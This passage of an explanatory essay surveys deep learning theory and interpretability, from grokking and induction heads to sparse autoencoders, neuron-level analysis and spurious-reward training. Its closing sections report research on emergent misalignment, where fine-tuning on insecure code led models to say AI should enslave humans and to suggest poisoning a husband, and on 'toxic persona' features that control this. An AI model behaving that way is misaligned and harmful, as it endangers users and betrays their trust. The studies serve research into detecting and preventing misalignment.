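where η is the learning rate. This works as long as the slope hardly changes between the two steps. Simon and colleagues describe it as a rule of thumb that theorists later clarified, so theory mainly tidied up.

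For Adam and related optimizers, theorists argued in 2022 that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Khona and colleagues followed this rule as they increased their batch size, so a batch four times as large got twice the learning rate. The rule doesn't determine the best batch size, which depends partly on whether a developer is shorter on time or money.

### How much credit does theory deserve?

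Critics of learning mechanics think its practical record is weak. They argue that most of this theory explains facts experimenters already knew. They accept μP as a partial exception, but say engineers could have found its rules by experiment or derived them from a toy model. They report that the engineers they talk to have found academic theory of little use for large language models.

The first complaint is mostly fair. For example, Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that training settles at the edge of stability, and the explanation came a year later. μP and Hyperball are exceptions, because theorists designed each method from an existing argument and then tested it.

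Yang and colleagues themselves support the point about toy models by showing that, in a linear network with one hidden layer, a single training step under ordinary settings makes the output grow in proportion to the width. This suggests that engineers could have had the main benefit without most of the difficult mathematics. But a toy model, like Carnot's ideal engine, is also a theory. Although the arithmetic was easy, the default settings in common software were still wrong in 2022, and people training large models were guessing.

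The engineers' testimony is harder to assess because it is anecdotal, and an engineer who uses PyTorch's Muon optimizer may benefit from Bernstein's work without having read it. But Simon and colleagues largely concede the engineers' point, though they have good reason to claim more for theory.

They reply that "local theories" of small parts of the process can help long before anyone has a theory of the whole model. Besides rules for hyperparameters and optimisers, they mention methods based on the neural tangent kernel for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. They also count scaling laws, which gives theory too much credit.

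The reply is right about μP and, with some reservations, about Muon. A 10 percent saving is far less than the twofold speed-up that Moonshot announced for Muon, but it is worth $10 million on a $100 million training run. Both successes, however, concern how far to move the weights at each step. The choice of training data also has a large effect on what a model can do, and Simon and colleagues still list predictive tools for that choice among their hopes for the theory.

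## How far does looking inside trained models close the gap?

Someone could use theory to set every hyperparameter of Nielsen's digit reader perfectly and still not know how it recognises a 4. Interpretability researchers instead start with a trained network and try to work out its method. One of their most complete successes is explaining a network that only does addition.

### Addition on a circle

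Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 plus 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

A network trained on a set of sums soon got all of them right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as a network that memorises would. Training continued, and after about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call it grokking when a network starts to generalise rather suddenly, long after it has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022.

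Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method from its weights. It places each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. As a runs from 0 to 112, the point goes round the circle k times. To get from the positions of two numbers to the position of their sum, the network uses a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

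with every angle multiplied by w. A similar rule gives the sine. Finally, each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is right and less when it is wrong. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, since 150 and 37 fall on the same point of the circle.

One circle leaves some answers nearly tied. With k = 14, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

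The team tested this explanation in several ways, since it could have been another appealing story, like the one about hidden units that detect strokes. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula built from the waves of a single circle. Replacing the outputs of those 433 units with the formula raised the loss by only 3 percent and didn't affect accuracy. When the team kept only the waves of the five circles in the network's final scores, the loss fell by 70 percent. Removing those waves from the hidden units' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

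For this task, the method can be described in a few lines, and a programmer could write the system by hand from that description. This meets the standard that Lillicrap and Kording set.

### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss when they kept only the waves of the five circles, and the loss on the training sums when they removed only those waves. If the network was relying on memory, removing the waves should raise the loss on the training sums very little.

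Removing the waves did little harm during the first 1,400 passes, when the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more harm, although accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. The network was already shifting from memory to addition, but the leftover memorised answers were spoiling its results on unseen sums. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay removed these leftovers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped at the end of a long, gradual change.

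Weight decay mattered because the addition method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) supports this with a simulation in which the training loss stays at exactly zero while the weights shrink as far as that constraint allows. The simulated network began to generalise after about 1,000 steps and formed circles.

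Nanda and colleagues can explain the jump, but they say they can't predict when it will happen, and their measurements require knowing which five circles the finished network uses. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work for a network that does only one task. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and training and test loss fell together, so grokking may matter little in practice.

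### Copying from earlier in the text

Transformers that predict text contain attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described pairs of heads that together continue a repeated pattern.

Suppose the name "Anna Kowalski" appears in a story and "Anna" appears again later. An attention head in an early layer has labelled each token with the one before it, so "Kowalski" is labelled as coming after "Anna". At the second "Anna", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token with that label and makes "Kowalski" more likely as the next word. The mechanism works on names and even random strings that never appeared in training. It needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's output.

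Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period early in training. In the same period, models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve has a visible bump. Models with one layer, which can't form induction heads, showed neither the abrupt improvement nor the bump. In small models, removing the heads also weakened this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

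*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses modular addition and induction heads as case studies, and argues from the addition network that interpretability can also reveal how networks learn their algorithms. However, both mechanisms are unusually easy to recognise. A researcher who knows trigonometry can recognise the cosines in the addition network, but most of what a language model does has no textbook formula to look for.

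### Too many concepts for the neurons

Anthropic (2023) concluded that hidden units, or neurons, are not a natural unit for human understanding, even though finding out what each one responds to is the obvious way to study a larger network. In one small language model, for example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation was superposition, the same overlap among directions that Liu and colleagues used to explain scaling laws. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 on its own would seem to mix up cats and chairs. A hundred neurons form 4,950 such pairs, and larger combinations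 allow far more.

To separate the concepts, Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first one's internal values. It takes the outputs of a layer's neurons, converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths, and tries to rebuild the original outputs from that list. Training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. This term penalizes the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature then stands for a single concept. Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 the company extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When its researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model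 kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, tries to do this in three steps:

1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's hidden units, made of sparse features that reproduce what those units pass on to later layers.
2. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest contributions as a graph.
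3. They change some of the features in the real model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model was therefore identifying the state as an intermediate step, not just using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

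The same researchers, led by Jack Lindsey, wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes as examples. Their substitute for one model picked the same next word as the original only about half the time, so each graph needs error terms that nobody can interpret. A quarter is a remarkable share for a system nobody designed, but it is a poor basis for general claims about how language models work, because the prompts that produce clear graphs may be the simple ones.

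### Dead salmon

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on features from sparse autoencoders were worse at recognising harmful requests than simple classifiers trained on the model's raw internal values. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

A more basic problem is that a method can find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to human emotions. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.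 One possible reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of the text it receives, so some of the features these methods find may come from the text.

A feature with a sensible label is weak evidence of how a network works unless the procedure that found it fails on an untrained network. Changing the feature and observing the effect is a better test, though Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal analyses can mislead. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its margin of error, and test it against explicit alternatives.

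Anthropic was still using sparse autoencoders in June 2026 but described them as unwieldy. Even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice. Anthropic's researchers were experimenting with averaging activations over a whole turn of conversation to reduce the number.

### Back to single neurons

The neurons may never have needed untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to find the original evidence for superposition, argued that researchers had misread it. The best-known example was a neuron in Google's image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post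 claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer made sense to him, but 99 to 100 percent of those in the new version did. If a shortage of neurons had made the original hard to interpret, improving the design without adding neurons should not have fixed it. Across versions that differed in size by up to 300 times, the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

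Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. A neuron can push its output up or down, and he counts each direction as a separate pole. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model. He thinks neurons seem to mix unrelated jobs largely because they develop new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

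Other researchers had been moving in this direction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and built a circuit-tracing method based on neurons.

The technical companion to Cammarata's essay is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues. They studied a language model in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons. When they switched off the 92.2 percent of neurons in those blocks that responded most weakly to each token, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to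 write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

That last result is hard to dismiss, because a vague description would not produce record-breaking examples. The other two are less decisive. Distinguishing a neuron's top-activating passages from random text is much easier than distinguishing them from near misses. And a small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in ability, as Zhao and colleagues found with one of their changes to the transformer.

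inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 models. Allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5 percent. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it had to keep was about twenty times as high. Larger models are therefore sparser, but an explanation of any one prediction has more parts.

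In November, Anthropic published its own study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still do unrelated things on different occasions.

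### Names and methods

Reactions to Cammarata's essay differed sharply. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work.

Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent can both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much less than knowing the method it helps carry out. In the addition network, a careful observer could correctly label 44 hidden units "responds to the circle with k = 14" and most of the rest in the same way, and might still not realise that the network was adding. The trigonometric rule explains how the labelled parts work together, and nobody has anything comparable for a whole language model.

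The dispute about superposition may also be narrower than it looks. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors argues that concepts overlap in the values passed from layer to layer, where space is short, but not in the hidden units, where overlap would cause too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons without undermining Liu and colleagues' explanation of scaling laws, which concerns the model's width.

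### Four assumptions

Simon and colleagues list four assumptions behind most interpretability research. They hope that a mathematical theory will establish when each one holds.

**Linear representation** is the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal values. If it holds, the network represents two features together by adding their directions, and a stronger feature by going further in the same direction. The success of the Golden Gate experiment supports this assumption, as does that of simple classifiers that read concepts from internal values. Some features need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, lie on a ring. According to an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, most methods could handle this, but researchers would have to start over if features don't add and scale properly.

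*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) provides evidence that researchers can't assume that doubling a direction in a language model's activations doubles its effect, or that two directions added together produce both of their effects. Hewitt trained one direction that makes a model perform four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two directions that each produce one task but together produce a third, unrelated one. Because he trained these directions to behave this way, they may seldom occur when a model reads ordinary text.

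**Locality** means that a feature or circuit belongs to particular parts of the network. It holds well for addition, where each group of hidden units works with one circle, and for induction heads. It holds less well for facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

**Sparsity**, the assumption that each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs, has gained the most support from the 2026 work. The switching-off experiments support a version of it for neurons across many models, though inneratom-ai found that the absolute numbers grow.

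**Compositionality** is the assumption that networks build complicated computations from simpler ones. An induction head depends on an earlier head, and the Austin answer depends on an intermediate step about Texas. These are good examples, but researchers noticed them because their parts were easy to separate, so they may not be typical. It is also unclear where one part ends and the next begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, set out to explain how circuits compete during training and decided that the harder problem was defining a circuit.

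The four are closer to rules of thumb for where to look than to laws, and none predicts a number as the theory of the edge of stability does. Biologists relied on such rules for a long time and made discoveries with them.

### Ambition and pragmatism

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for a theory. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanation of how networks work, and a pragmatic camp, which wants methods for particular problems. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the addition network, now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and argues for the pragmatic approach.

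The pragmatists can point to useful results that don't depend on a complete account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to list the concepts that a model is poised to put into words, and used it to find reasoning steps that never appear in the output. Their method leaves most of the model's processing unexplained. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, judged neurons by their usefulness and found that they steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, so the classifier is generally the better choice for a company that only wants to catch harmful text.

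However, a trained classifier finds only what its examples taught it to find, which is the best argument for more ambitious interpretability. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the neuron findings, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's founders hoped to anticipate behaviour nobody had yet seen. Shone and Dunlap's second study shows what that might look like. They examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about computer security. The models scored badly on tests of that knowledge, as intended. The scores alone would not have revealed whether the knowledge had been removed or hidden, but the neurons helped to show that most of the methods appeared to have hidden it.

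Both camps describe networks after training. They explain much less about why training produced these mechanisms, a question that interpretability shares with the theory of training.

### Volume and stages

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a book in 2009, tries to connect the two. It measures how much room there is around a good setting of the parameters. Take a network with one parameter x, and compare the losses x² and x⁴. To keep the loss below 0.0001, x must stay within 0.01 of zero in the first case and within 0.1 in the second. More generally, the room shrinks as

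volume ∝ (allowed loss)^λ

where λ is ½ for x² and ¼ for x⁴. Researchers call λ the learning coefficient. In a textbook statistical model it is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network many parameters can change together without affecting the output, which makes λ smaller. Twice λ is therefore a serious candidate for the effective number of parameters that Breiman asked for.

Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain n examples, will concentrate where

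n × loss + λ × ln n

is lowest. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 100. With 10,000 examples the totals are about 1,092 and 1,421, so the simple solution wins. With 20,000 they are about 2,099 and 1,990, and the learner switches to the complicated one. The theory thus predicts that learning can go in jumps, with one internal structure replacing another, and that λ should change when it does.

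Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on a small two-layer language model made only of attention heads. At many points in training, they estimated λ by moving the weights at random near their current values and measuring how much the loss rose. They used several turning points in the resulting curve to divide training into stages, then examined what the model could do in each stage. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow one another, then common longer phrases. It then developed heads that look at the previous token, and after those, induction heads, so the two halves of the copying mechanism formed in the order the model uses them.

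Impressively, a single number, calculated without any knowledge of induction heads, picked out the periods when they formed. But the number didn't identify the heads themselves, and the researchers knew what to look for from Olsson's earlier work. The argument also has a gap, because gradient descent follows one path and doesn't weigh all possible settings as Watanabe's learner does. His formula depends on the number of examples, while Hoogland's stages depend on training time. Simon and colleagues see this research as using different tools to pursue the same goal as learning mechanics.

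### From circles to theorems

Mathematicians have got further with the addition network. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks consistently used circles, although many other settings of the weights would also give correct sums. Ten months later, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) that the circles are the best solution in a precise sense.

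Morwani and colleagues used the margin, the amount by which the right answer outscores the best wrong one. Making all of a network's weights larger can always increase its margin, so they fixed the total size of the weights and asked which network has the largest margin on its hardest sum. Earlier work had shown that training with a very slight penalty on large weights favours this network, provided that training finds the lowest possible loss. They studied addition on a clock with p hours, where p is prime, in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their totals. They proved that when such a network has the largest possible margin and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, every hidden unit works with a single circle and every possible circle appears somewhere in the network.

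Networks that Morwani and colleagues trained came close to the predicted margin and had the predicted weights. Their theorem also covers networks that combine operations other than addition, such as rearrangements of a set of objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had extended Nanda's analysis to these networks, and Morwani and colleagues derived the networks' features from a branch of algebra that describes symmetry.

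The theorem only partly matches Nanda's network. With 113 hours there are 56 different circles, and the theorem requires all of them, but Nanda's transformer used five. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to that transformer, which has a different architecture and trained on only some of the sums. Morwani and colleagues also measured the size of the weights in an unusual way to make the proof work. So the theorem explains why a network would use circles, but not why this one used only five.

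It also does not show how gradient descent gets there from random weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a similar network. At the start, each hidden unit contains a little of every circle's wave. The paper proves that the wave with the best combination of starting strength and alignment between the unit's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates. Which wave dominates therefore depends on the unit's random starting weights. In experiments on a 23-hour clock, the network's 512 hidden units covered all 11 possible circles, and the errors of individual units largely cancelled out.

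*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that an earlier theoretical analysis assumes from the outset that waves are the right way to describe the weights. The newer paper tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training sums. Theorists were still working on why training produces this method almost four years after Nanda and colleagues identified it in the weights.

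## Which surprises are worth explaining, and do any bear on safety?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge argue that a lot of research on deep learning's surprises is badly aimed. They discuss double descent, grokking and "lottery tickets" (small trainable networks hidden inside large ones). They call all three edge cases, because the effects defy intuition but seldom turn up when people build AI systems for use. Since an edge case causes engineers no trouble, an explanation that covers only the edge case may be worth no more than the solution to a puzzle. Jeffares and van der Schaar still want researchers to study these effects, but as tests of broad theories about how networks learn.

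They searched the papers accepted by three leading conferences in 2024 for the phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket". At least one phrase appeared in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. The search also counted papers that mention a phrase only in passing, so the total of 389 is better evidence of how well known the puzzles are than of how much research is done on them.

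They conclude that double descent, grokking and lottery tickets have limited direct practical importance but have been useful to researchers. The usual precautions against overfitting tend to remove the double descent peak, but the effect led researchers to rethink what they believed about model size. Grokking appears mainly on small artificial tasks, and researchers have had to make the starting weights much larger to produce it on other kinds of data. But studying it led one team to find a numerical flaw in the softmax function and develop a more stable replacement. Lottery tickets never became a practical method, though the idea influenced ways of compressing and fine-tuning models.

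### Counting primes

Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a worthless explanation to show what one looks like. They rounded every parameter of a network to the nearest whole number and counted the primes. In standard double descent and grokking experiments, the count closely tracked performance on new data. This correlation could be presented as support for a unified theory in which networks generalise by acquiring prime-valued weights.

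The actual explanation is mundane. Most weights start close to zero, and neither 0 nor 1 is prime. In the grokking experiment, the weights grow late in training, around when the network starts to generalise, so primes appear then. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also have more weights to count.

The parody is a good warning against judging a theory by how well it fits the curves that inspired it. But a simple intervention would refute the parody's theory. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the number of primes without changing any output. The better explanations of grokking have passed such tests, since removing the waves that Nanda and colleagues identified ruined the network's answers. A narrow explanation can therefore have real content, and Jeffares and van der Schaar's complaint about narrow explanations is really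 about usefulness.

### Lottery tickets

Researchers had known for decades that they could delete many of a trained network's weights with little loss of performance. But when they gave the smaller network new random weights and trained it from scratch, it learned badly. A network apparently needed more weights to learn than to store what it had learned.

Jonathan Frankle, then a doctoral student, found in 2018 that the starting weights made the difference. His method was as follows:

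1. Save the random starting value of every weight in a large network.
2. Train the network, then delete the weights that matter least.
3. Return the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
4. Train the smaller network.

This time the smaller network could match the original. It could not when given fresh random values from the same distribution, so its success depended on the particular values it started with, which were in effect a winning lottery ticket. One published form of the lottery ticket hypothesis holds that any large, randomly initialised network contains a smaller one that can match its accuracy when trained alone for no longer than the full network.

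This suggested that companies could train the small network from the start and save most of the cost. But the only reliable way to find the small network is to train the large one first, usually many times. If each round deletes a fifth of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave about 11 percent of them and require ten full training runs before the final one. AI chips also work best on full grids of numbers, and deleting weights leaves scattered holes in those grids.

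In an interview with Ella Scallan, *Embracing empiricism* (2026), Frankle said that he still sees new papers on how to find tickets and generally tells people to work on something more relevant. He considers the result itself "a small insight" and thinks the paper's lasting effect was on how people do research, because it helped make careful experiments respectable. In 2018, many computer scientists distrusted claims about learning that came without a theorem. At a job interview, one person asked Frankle whether he planned to do anything "principled".

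Lottery tickets are the clearest example in support of Jeffares and van der Schaar, because the discoverer agrees with them. The example is also awkward, because in 2018 people expected the discovery to make training cheaper, and its actual benefits were different. A committee ranking projects by likely usefulness might therefore have approved this one for the wrong reason.

### Curiosity and cheap experiments

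Some researchers will reply that curiosity is reason enough. Jeffares and van der Schaar don't object to curiosity, but they doubt that it alone motivates many people in deep learning. They cite a study of the values expressed in machine learning papers, which found that more than half explicitly mentioned real-world use. This is a fair point about the field's habits, but it has little force against someone who is motivated only by curiosity.

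Another objection is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will prove useful. One reply is that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies and researchers make such estimates all the time. This is right about the average project but less reassuring about the rare ones that matter most, since engineers ignored Carnot's book for decades.

A better defence of this research is its low cost. A student can produce grokking on one ordinary computer, whereas most universities cannot run even one experiment on a commercial-sized model. Jeffares and van der Schaar also list low cost among the subject's attractions. They want researchers to share code, report negative results and compare rival explanations directly, so that studies build on one another. Several years of a good mathematician's time are still expensive, even if the computing is cheap.

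### Abilities that arrived suddenly

Some surprises turn out to be smaller than they looked. As language models grew, several abilities, which researchers called emergent, seemed to appear suddenly, with small models scoring close to zero and larger ones doing well. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2023 reply from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues that the jump often comes from how people score the answers.

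Take a sum whose answer has five digits, and suppose a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer turns steady progress into a leap:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent |
| 70 percent | 17 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 percent |
| 98 percent | 90 percent |

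Accuracy measured per digit improves gradually, which leaves nothing mysterious to explain. Grokking also looks much less dramatic on a graph of the loss than on a graph of accuracy.

This removes the need for a special theory of sudden jumps, but the practical problem remains. Someone using the model to add up invoices needs all five digits to be correct. The smoother measure helps with forecasting only if someone chose it before the jump and knows how to convert it into the score that matters. There may be no such measure for harmful behaviour. Rao and colleagues note that researchers lack a smooth, well-calibrated scale for how misaligned a model is.

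### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025, researchers reported a stranger result: a model got better at mathematics when they rewarded its solutions at random. A common training method is to have a model write many solutions to a problem, reward the ones with the right answer, and adjust the weights to make rewarded solutions more likely. Random rewards should benefit good and bad solutions equally and so teach the model nothing. Yet they raised the MATH-500 test score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

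*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that in follow-up tests by other researchers, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. Researchers also gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest of the problem 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model, which strongly suggests that Qwen had seen the test during training.

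*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Qwen improved steadily on these with correct rewards and erratically with random ones, and its performance collapsed when the rewards favoured wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the random rewards had activated memorised answers.

Contamination may not be the whole story. The training rule limits, or "clips", how far one update can change the probability of a token. The original explanation was that clipping favours what the model already tends to do, and Qwen already tended to reason in a code-like style, which helped it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also emphasises clipping, which it says makes a model more confident. The researchers believe their own training data was clean. A third group thinks clipping has too little effect to matter and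 that random rewards can also help strong models other than Qwen.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a result that none of the earlier accounts predicts. Two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model turned out differently after training on exactly the same solutions with exactly the same random rewards, so luck in which solutions got rewarded can't explain the difference. The claim that random rewards teach reasoning has therefore narrowed to a question about what particular models already know. Even without an answer, engineers had already learned from the episode to test new training methods on several model families and on problems newer than the models.

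### Insecure code

Other surprises matter even if nobody ever explains them. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model's answers to questions on other subjects then included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion of antifreeze muffins for an unwanted husband. Its answers were clearly malicious 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The team called this emergent misalignment.

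The researchers found this by accident while testing whether models can describe their own habits. The fine-tuned model rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100, which made them curious enough to investigate.

The effect requires bad examples, since models trained on correct code stayed normal. The apparent purpose of the code matters too. The misalignment didn't appear when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. Other researchers soon got higher rates of misalignment, up to 40 percent according to Quanta Magazine, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips.

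In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect with wrong advice on eight subjects, including car maintenance and mathematics. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they concluded that general badness must be easy for training to reach, probably because the model already represents it.

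### Personas, erosion and distance

To find that representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave much better. On this account, a model learns many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it act like one of the nastier ones.

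Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adds a controlled test with artificial data. For a hard task, bad behaviour learned in narrow training spread further if the model had seen more of that behaviour in its original training.

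*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave some bad answers in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on wrong advice made its answers broadly malicious, much like those of the ordinary version after fine-tuning.

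Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago think the personas are a distraction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal values before any fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the model's answer after fine-tuning. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect match between closeness and malice and 0 no relationship. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that internal values from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

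That is a forecast, though a limited one. It ranks questions by how badly a model will answer them, but doesn't establish how malicious the model will be overall. Li and colleagues also averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result, so a forecast for one question would be less accurate.

Their other experiments show how much misalignment depends on the training data. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. They also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that same model reduced misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent.

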